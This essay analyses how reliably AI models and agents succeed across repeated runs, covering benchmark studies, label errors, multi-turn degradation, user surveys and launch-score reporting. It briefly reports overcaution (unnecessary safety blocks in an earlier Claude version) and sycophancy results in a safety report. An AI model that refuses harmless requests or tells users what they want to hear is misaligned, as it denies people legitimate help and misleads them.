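Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each task 20 times, which shows much more clearly how reliable an agent is on individual tasks. The team, from Microsoft and four universities, built Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks at five fictional companies. The tasks include returning goods to an online shop, changing a hotel booking, updating a car insurance policy and getting access to software at work. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, and the agent changes records in a database. A run fails if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. Thirty tasks also check the agent's final message.

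The team tested 18 models. The table shows six of the stronger ones, including two whose weights anyone can download, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 86.79% | 67 | 82 |
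| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 54 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of its runs, but its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. It passed all 20 runs on 231 of the 507 tasks and failed all 20 on another 147. The remaining 129 tasks, about a quarter, had mixed results, and on those Astra succeeded almost exactly half the time. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, it almost certainly wouldn't have passed all 20 runs on any of them, because the probability of doing so on a given task would have been about 1 in 48,000 (0.5831²⁰ ≈ 0.00002).

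Kimi-K3's average was within a point of Astra's, but on 408 tasks, or 80% of them, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. It completed nearly all the tasks at least once but very few of them every time.

If each task came up equally often, the two models would make about the same number of mistakes, roughly 417 and 426 per 1,000 requests, but they would suit different uses. If a company ran each kind of request 20 times and let the agent handle only the kinds it always got right, Astra could handle 231 of the 507 kinds and Kimi-K3 only 68. The company would still need more testing, because 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. If the company could instead check results automatically and retry until one was right, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice, because it solved 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for Astra.

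The published pass^20 figures are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues say they calculate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives partial credit to a task with 19 successes. But their figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks it passed every time (241 of 507), so they may have calculated it differently. The counts in the last column are safer to compare. On those counts, Claude Opus 5 and Astra are still far ahead of the other models, but too close to each other to rank.

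Failures in this kind of work can also be hard to notice. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some records and closed the conversation normally, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. An operator who only watches for error messages would miss these failures.

Some failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Each task accepts only one final state of the database. The team removed tasks with several defensible outcomes, but if any remain, a model that always reads a rule differently from the task's author would fail all 20 runs. This could explain some of Astra's 147 failures. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Automatic checks flagged 6.3% of 19,390 customer messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these. The team also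 ran most models at a medium effort setting with a cap of 4,096 tokens per response, which may have lowered some models' scores.

### Coding and computer use

Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested them on 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. The tasks involve answering questions about the code, writing tests, and reorganising code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times.

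GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had a pass@1 of 41.9% and the same pass^3, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 31.6% and 14.4%. Here too, the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If GPT-5.4 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 would have been only 8.2%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also ran some models in a minimal harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 5.5 points lower there than in the Codex harness, at 38.0%, but its pass^3 hardly changed, at 28.9%. So Codex seems to have helped mostly on tasks where the agent still failed at least once. A developer that looked only at the average would have seen a clear improvement. The effect may not be general, since Claude Code raised both of Opus 4.7's scores by two or three points. Differences of this size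 are also close to the margin of error.

Part of the inconsistency in SWE Atlas may come from the grading. A language model grades each solution against a checklist of 10 to 17 items on average, and the agent has to satisfy all the required ones. If the model grades one borderline item differently from run to run, a solution can fail even when it is as good as one that passed.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to find out why an agent fails at a task it has already completed. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks done by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Their GPT-5 agent attempted each task ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time.

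The researchers then changed one condition at a time and measured the effect on pass^3. The first test used small models with public weights because the researchers needed to control how the software picks each token.

| Change | Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness in choosing tokens | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| No randomness in choosing tokens | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
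| No randomness in choosing tokens | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

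Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third. The two it helped still failed at least once on many tasks they had solved in another run, because the computer they were operating didn't behave identically each time. Cosmetic changes to the screen made Claude significantly less reliable.

Clearer instructions helped all three models that received them. For GPT-5 and Claude, they worked slightly better than letting the agent retry up to five times without feedback, but for Kimi the retries worked better. The largest gains came from retries with specific feedback, which raised Kimi's pass^3 from 35.7% to 63.4%. But the feedback came from a simulated user with access to the grading results, and real customers seldom know so precisely what went wrong.

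Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions by looking at what the grading software would check. Some of the agents' apparent unreliability therefore came from guessing what a vague request meant. An agent may choose one reasonable interpretation on one run and another on the next, and the grader accepts only one. Operators face the same problem with real customers, but they can reduce it without waiting for a better model by rewriting their instructions or having the agent ask a question first.

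### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an imperfect model's failures are predictable. Some people argue that nobody needs to measure reliability separately, because better models will succeed more often until they succeed every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect model would be reliable, just as a classifier that never makes a mistake treats every group fairly. But they say models will stay well short of perfect on realistic tasks, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

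The point about harder benchmarks is the weaker part of this reply, because a new benchmark doesn't make refund requests harder. An airline that uses an agent only for refunds can benefit from every improvement. The objection is fairly strong for a job that stays the same, but weaker if companies respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

The formula for outcome consistency shows how close to perfect an agent must be for the objection to hold. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², and equals that minimum when the agent's success rate is the same on every task.

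| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent with 99% average accuracy has to be consistent, but one with 60% could have almost any level of consistency. The leading agents in the Thinkingbox, SWE Atlas and OSWorld experiments averaged between about 40% and 70% under normal conditions. At those averages, the lowest possible consistency score is never above 0.16, so only experiments can show whether more accurate agents also tend to be more reliable.

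Reliability does improve to some extent as models become more capable. In SWE Atlas, the two strongest models kept about two-thirds of their average score when all three runs had to succeed, while the weakest, Minimax M2.5, kept only 39%. In Thinkingbox, no model with an average below 40% had a pass^20 above 16%. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, though their accuracy improved faster than their reliability. They also found that small models are often more consistent, but this is weak counterevidence because a model can be consistent by always failing.

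Among the best models, pass@1 predicts pass^20 poorly. Six models in Thinkingbox had a pass@1 between 57% and 67%, but their pass^20 ranged from 17.6% to 47.5%, a factor of 2.7.

For example, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, pass@1 fell by 7 points while pass^20 rose by 16. Astra solved 71% of tasks at least once, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. So the newer model was less capable but more reliable on this benchmark. Li and colleagues don't explain why. Training may have pushed Astra towards a single approach to each task, which would help when that approach is right and hurt when it is wrong, but their experiment can't confirm this.

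These results give some support to the view that reliability will improve without special attention. Claude Opus 5 and Astra, their developers' newest flagship models in the Thinkingbox comparison, have by far the highest pass^20 scores. Both came out after the models in the Princeton study, so its finding of low outcome consistency may already be out of date for the best agents. But this evidence comes from one benchmark, and nobody could have predicted Astra's improvement from its average score, which was lower than that of either earlier OpenAI model in the table.

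## Tests on easy questions and ordinary requests

Much of what people ask a model is far easier than the problems in launch announcements, and they expect it to answer easy questions correctly every time. Published scores are a poor guide to whether it does, because developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once models get about 95% of it right. At that rate, the airline's refund agent would only just break even without review.

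### Label errors and the last few failures

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes a pattern that most benchmarks follow. Researchers publish a benchmark when models score below 50% on it. Scores climb, then level off at 90% to 95%. Researchers then call the benchmark "saturated", attribute the remaining failures to mistakes in the answer key, and move on to something harder. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the best models went from about 34% in 2021 to nearly 97%, and some developers then left it out of the results they reported at launch.

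Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key hide a model's last few failures. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95%, and one that fails on 2% of the remaining questions scores about 93%. A reader who knows the key has some errors could easily conclude that both models have mastered the subject.

To separate models' mistakes from errors in the benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues took questions from fifteen old benchmarks covering school maths, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and pictures. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and deleted questions that were ambiguous, lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves, such as a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. They call the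 cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

The researchers sampled 300 GSM8K questions, deleted 26 and corrected the answer to one. The effect of this cleaning varied a lot between question sets.

| Set | Questions before | Questions after | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths word problems) | 300 | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
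| GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems) | 300 | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Flaws in the benchmarks caused about three-quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP and half of those on GSM8K, but only a tenth of those on Winograd.

The average model made only about five errors on the 27 faulty GSM8K questions, so models usually gave the official answer even when the question was flawed. Some flaws may be minor enough that a sensible guess matches the official answer. The models may also have seen the answers in training, in which case their scores on the sound questions are too high as well.

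OpenAI's o1, at its high effort setting, did best, with 13 errors on the 2,752 text questions in the cleaned sets (99.5% accuracy). The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 39 errors, 21 of them in high-school maths, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made 66. Five of o1's errors were on Winograd. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

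Some failures followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students would need, it answered 738, although they fit exactly into 737. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Either fault would barely change an average over thousands of mixed questions, but users who often ask that kind of question would notice it.

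In the cleaned sets, nobody checked the questions that every model got "right", so a wrong official answer remains if all the models agreed with it. The sets also leave out coding and tool use, and they are too small to rule out low failure rates. By the rule of three, a perfect score on the 100 questions of the smallest set rules out only failure rates above 3%. A perfect score on all 2,752 text questions would rule out rates above about 0.11%, just short of showing 99.9% reliability.

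Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models were also more reliable, but concluded that scaling models further doesn't seem to close the gap between capability and reliability. Their results fit the finding better than the conclusion, since average error rates across the text categories ranged from 11.1% for Mistral Small, the weakest model, to 0.75% for o1.

### Larger models and easy questions

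A few months earlier, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) had reached a gloomier conclusion about older models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. The study covers 32 models dating from 2020 to 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's Llama series and the open BLOOM project.

The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and rearrange or extract information from a text. Each question came in 15 wordings. The researchers asked people how likely an average person would be to fail, and used the answers to rate every question's difficulty from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for instance, has a difficulty of about 35.

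Zhou and colleagues marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, an evasion or text that doesn't answer the question. Separating avoidant answers from incorrect ones matters because a user can see that a refusal is a failure but may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Larger and newer models gave more correct answers, but mostly to harder questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at medium and high difficulty, but not clearly on easy questions. No Llama model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty level. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

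Non-answers almost disappeared in GPT-4. Training models to follow instructions had replaced many of them with correct answers, but also many with plausible wrong ones. In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. They were fairly reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to verify.

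The paper's title overstates its results. The newer models were right more often and less sensitive to wording, which are both kinds of reliability. But users had no range of questions, however easy, on which they could count on a correct answer or at least a refusal, and in that sense the models were less reliable. "Easy" is also relative. The three city questions the paper gives as examples all have a difficulty above 90, including one about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. The study also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and an agent with a calculator can easily add 100-digit numbers.

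Evidence from later models is mixed. In a document that accompanies the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that the problem persisted in models released after GPT-4, but not how common it was.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) introduces a more systematic measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, larger models tended to have longer horizons. Their multiplication mistakes were also concentrated on problems with many carries, such as 34 × 29, which people find hard too. Zhou and colleagues had looked for this kind of pattern and seldom found it. Small models made scattered mistakes and did better on problems that appeared in their training text. A single unexpected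 mistake limits the horizon, so a model's accuracy can rise a lot while its horizon hardly changes.

### Routine questions in 2026

Newer models make fewer mistakes on some routine questions. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts the invented facts, typing errors, repetitive loops and critical mistakes that models make in Japanese conversations about stroke care. All seven models tested in October 2025 made at least three errors, and the worst made 15. Of the nine tested in June 2026, the worst made four errors, and four models made none: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, which a hospital could run on its own computers.

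GLM-5.2 was one of the models that made four errors, whereas its predecessor, GLM-5.1, made none. With counts this low, the difference may be due to chance, but a hospital that had chosen GLM-5.1 for its clean record would want to run the test again before upgrading.

Results vary much more on *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a set of 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up roofs and bridges. About half the problems come from textbooks. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of the problems, while GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, solved 64.5%. Accuracy was only weakly related to a model's release date. Among the models released in July 2026, it ranged from 64.5% to 95.5%.

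All thirteen models solved 49 of the truss problems. Only seven models solved one that asks which bars carry no force, which engineering students learn to spot by inspection. These are student exercises rather than everyday questions, but the results show that a buyer can't assume a recent model is dependable at textbook work.

The best models' near-perfect results come mostly from questions that include all the needed information from the start. But in Thinkingbox's simulated customer conversations, every model failed at least a third of its runs.

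### Requests spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by splitting complete questions across several messages. In one question, Jay is making snowballs. The first message asks only how long it will be until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Given all of this at once, a model can work out that he needs five hours.

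A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers used 600 questions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, school maths and summaries. They tested 15 models and ran each version of each question ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

On average, models scored 39% lower when the request was split across several messages than when it came in one. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, since models kept 95% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same problem when the request was split over only two messages.

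Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts. They define a model's "aptitude" on a question as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, which is close to its best result, and its "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When requests were split, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, with an average gap of 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same question. The more able models were also more reliable when the request came in a single message, but all the models were about equally unreliable when it was split.

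This division needs careful reading because four of the six tasks are scored as simply right or wrong. On such a task, a model that succeeds in between two and eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If its chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every question, its aptitude would hardly change but its unreliability would rise sharply. The result therefore shows that models could still do most of the tasks at least some of the time, not that a single attempt was nearly as good as before. In terms of repeated attempts, pass@k fell much less than pass^k.

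The transcripts suggest that the conversations went wrong because models answered before they had all the facts and guessed the missing ones. When they later received those facts, they built on their earlier wrong answer instead of starting again. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote answers about a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

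Removing randomness helped much less in conversation than in single messages. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete requests, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on split ones. Repeating the facts worked better. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o solved 93.0% of the complete requests and 59.1% of the split ones, and adding a final message that restated everything raised its score on split requests to 76.6%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one and put everything in the first message.

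The simulated users gave one fact at a time, whereas a real person might give most of the facts at once or say that an answer looks wrong. Laban and colleagues nevertheless think their experiment understates the problem, because the simulated users stayed on the subject and eventually supplied every fact.

The newest models in their experiment date from spring 2025, so the drop may be larger or smaller today. The Thinkingbox results show that models are still inconsistent in conversation. But Thinkingbox has no single-message version of its tasks, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the conversation itself.

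### What people use models for

Prominent benchmarks concentrate on software repairs, competition maths and graduate-level science. People's accounts of what AI does for them cover a wider range. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025, and Claude sorted their answers into categories.

Among the respondents, 14% most wanted help with organising their lives, such as managing schedules. When asked what AI had already done for them, 32% described faster or automated work, such as programming, drafting and summarising. Another 17% had mainly used AI to think through problems, 10% had learned something with its help, and 6% had received emotional support. Coding benchmarks cover part of the faster or automated work, but neither they nor contest problems cover much of the rest.

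These figures reflect what people chose to mention in an interview, not how often they make each kind of request. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses data on actual use of Claude and finds that work-related requests drop at weekends. The mix of requests a model handles therefore changes even within a week, and a test suite of only office work would miss part of it.

Part of the gap between use and testing is hard to avoid, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can mark, and a good conversation about a difficult decision has no answer key. But plenty of ordinary requests do have checkable answers. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks is to shorten each keynote talk in a conference agenda by 15 minutes and move everything after it forward. Another is to read a patient's history and list the prescribed drugs alphabetically, leaving out any the patient is allergic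 to. A program can mark both, and a mistake in either would matter to someone.

Some testers have started to choose subjects closer to real work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced three of the ten tests in its index with less familiar ones. The new tests cover economically useful work, recalling facts without guessing, and reasoning. The company dropped the old tests because the best models had largely mastered them, so the index now covers less of what models should always get right.

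Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's interviews, raised by 26.7% of respondents, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 37% said that AI's mistakes got in the way of good decisions, and most of them had experienced this themselves, while only 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. Lawyers were more likely than most to have run into unreliable answers, with nearly half having done so, but they were also the most likely to have seen AI improve their decisions.

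The survey supports a narrower claim than its headline might suggest. Respondents named 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was one of several worries for many who mentioned it. Anthropic's unreliability category covers invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and the time it takes to check answers. It doesn't distinguish between a model that is always wrong about something, one that is wrong a third of the time, and one that got worse after an update.

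The respondents were also active users, who have had more chances to see mistakes than most people. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time for its Public Record series. The most common fears among those Americans were job losses (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%). The two surveys used different methods, so their percentages aren't comparable.

### The case against easy tests

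Researchers have a good reason to abandon easy tests: a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Even some difficult tests now have this problem. GPT-5.5 scores 97% on AIME and HMMT, two demanding maths competitions for school students, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena testing platform, concludes that they no longer help to distinguish the leading models. Testers have limited time and money, and another set of primary-school sums would do little to help a buyer choose between frontier models.

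That argument is right about ranking, but it doesn't apply to regression tests, which the old version should pass almost every time. A saturated benchmark with a clean answer key is close to what a developer needs for them. High scores on final answers can hide other weaknesses, though. The MathArena researchers found that models often "prove" false statements.

Sceptics also point out that many famous failures come from trick questions. Few people need a chatbot to count the letter r in "strawberry", and a model that can't do it may still handle refunds well. Vendrow and colleagues partly agree, and they left out questions designed to make models fail because such questions seldom resemble what a deployed model handles. But their bus calculation is not a trick question, and neither is asking which of two events came second.

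A new model may also stop failing on an old question without being more reliable. Once a question becomes famous, its answer is all over the web and can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then answer that question correctly and still fail on others like it. Vendrow and colleagues addressed this by writing software that generates new examples of each pattern, with different events or numbers. A developer could do the same for every fault that users report, and test each new version on fresh examples.

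## What leaderboards, papers and model launches report

Developers may rerun hundreds of old tests on a new version, but customers see only the results that appear in the announcement, on leaderboards and in the news. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each released a new flagship model in October or November 2026, and these four launches give a good idea of which results customers see.

Google and Anthropic emphasise hard problems. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes Google's model as "Built to solve your hardest problems". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with achievements such as solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. OpenAI and Meta put more weight on ordinary work. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at making slides and spreadsheets that follow a company's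 template. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) mentions insurance claims and leases.

### The conditions behind the scores

Prominent scores tend to come from high-effort settings. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the X-high effort level on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an agent's changes to real code are good enough to accept. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic recommends a different model, Opus 5.5, at medium effort for most tasks. A customer who follows that advice is using a different model and a different setting from the ones that produced the 49.1% score. A developer can also change the default effort after launch, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

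Meta's best scores come from a version that many customers can't use. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that, with every model at maximum effort, Muse Wonder Full scores 59.1 on the Personal Superintelligence Index, compared with 55.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, 54.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 54.3 for the base version of Muse Wonder. Only the base version is available through Meta's API, which developers use to build models into their own products. Full requires a subscription to Meta's coding product. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, counts 14 results in Meta's table. The two Muse Wonder models lead on seven, but the base version beats all three rivals on only four.

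The table below compares the four launches. "Not mentioned" means not mentioned in this news coverage: for OpenAI, ASCII.jp; for Anthropic, Mint and Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*; for Google, elbalad.news' *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*; and for Meta, Hindustan Times and Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. The setting for Google's model comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

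| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release in 2026 | 17 November | 9 November | 13 October | 12 October |
| Effort setting behind a prominent score | Maximum | X-high | High, its top setting | Maximum |
| What customers get | Default effort not mentioned | Advice to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks | Default effort not mentioned | Full for subscribers, base version through the API |
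| Number of runs, error range, pass^k or 80% horizon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tasks on which it does worse than its predecessor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* comes closest to filling one of the gaps by labeling a coding score of 0.79 as pass@1, but it doesn't give the number of runs behind the score.

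These gaps don't prove that the companies withheld the figures. Developers also publish system cards, long documents about how they tested a model, which can disclose more. Some of Anthropic's earlier cards give the number of trials averaged for a coding score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous version, reports "mixed" results on the company's standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5, and says that the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. The newer card, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the originality of a small change to existing work.

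But a system card can make a new model look better than it is. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that Google's safety report compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. He finds this clearest in the results on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A customer moving from either older model needs the same baseline throughout, because switching baselines can hide a regression.

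### Evidence of dependability in the launches

A few launch claims concern everyday dependability. OpenAI's LifeVal test covers problems such as managing a family budget, finding a home and planning meals. According to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, beat GPT-6 Astra on this test at about a seventh of the cost. Playtech doesn't report how often either model failed, but LifeVal's problems are much closer to ordinary requests than those in a mathematics contest.

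Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 makes about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than the previous version. This improves reliability for users such as a nurse whose harmless question about a drug used to trigger the safeguards.

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google engineers who used Argon in the company's coding product submitted over 35% more agent-written code, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback withdraws a change that caused trouble, so this figure reflects failures that got past review. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third while submissions rose by 35%, the rate per submission roughly halved (0.67/1.35 = 0.50). If the reported drop is already in the rate, the rate fell by nearly a third. Either would be a substantial improvement, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many nines of reliability the engineers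 now have.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) addresses the suspicion that developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, which critics call "benchmaxxing". It acknowledges that two models with similar scores can differ a lot on unfamiliar tasks. Meta plotted scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in the later stages of training against scores on kinds it had not, at several effort settings. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an older model, Muse Spark 1.3, predicted. This bears on whether a model can cope with new kinds of request, but the plot shows averages, not how results vary across repeated runs.

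### One number for each model

The easiest way for a leaderboard to rank models is to give each one a single number. Artificial Analysis announced that Google was "back as one of the top three labs" because Argon scored 53 on its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52. In the Thinkingbox experiment, models with similar averages had very different pass^20 scores, and models with Index scores this close could easily differ as much in consistency.

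A rank also doesn't show how good the winner is. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announces first place on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. In Meta's own comparison on that benchmark, published a month earlier, Muse Wonder Full led with a score of 13.1, and the best model from another company, GPT-6 Astra, scored 8.6. A law firm needs to know how much of a model's work it could use, which first place doesn't show.

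*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses ideas from economics to analyse this problem. It treats leaderboards and practitioners as consumers of models and compares what each gains from a new one. A leaderboard gains only when a model scores high enough to move up the ranking. A practitioner also benefits from smaller improvements, but has to pay for computing power, wait for answers and tolerate the model's weaknesses. A slow, expensive model can therefore be worth a lot to a leaderboard but little to the people who would run it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to publish model size, energy use and speed so that users could work out a model's value for themselves.

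Leaderboards have since done part of this. Artificial Analysis reports a cost per task, which was $1.99 for Argon at its introductory price and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. That figure still leaves out the cost of failures, which can easily outweigh the price. The refund agent, for example, saves $5 when it is right and costs $95 when it is wrong, so each extra failure makes the airline $100 worse off. If a refund cost as much to process as a task in the index, a success rate 1.3 percentage points lower would cancel out Argon's $1.27 price advantage.

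### Choosing the best configuration

A developer that can choose among several configurations will usually get a higher score than one that has to use a fixed setup. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores, published on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

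The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, because the higher one reflects OpenAI's engineering of the harness as well as the model's ability. The higher score may be the better guide for a customer whose product has the same memory features. But that 99.9% is a result for the model and harness together, and it doesn't show that they would be equally reliable outside these games.

Smaller discrepancies can change which model ranks first. Meta's table lists Muse Wonder Full at 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. According to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, the benchmark's official leaderboard lists it at 53.1%, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 51.3%. The 4.4-point gap between Muse Wonder Full's two scores is more than twice its 1.8-point lead on the official leaderboard. A different harness or ordinary variation between runs could explain the gap.

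Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if the model and harness stay the same. In the ten-run tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best run would have been about one to three points above an agent's average, assuming the scores were spread evenly around it. Even an honest team that tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one will report a score that reflects some luck along with any real improvement.

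### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The paper analyses about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

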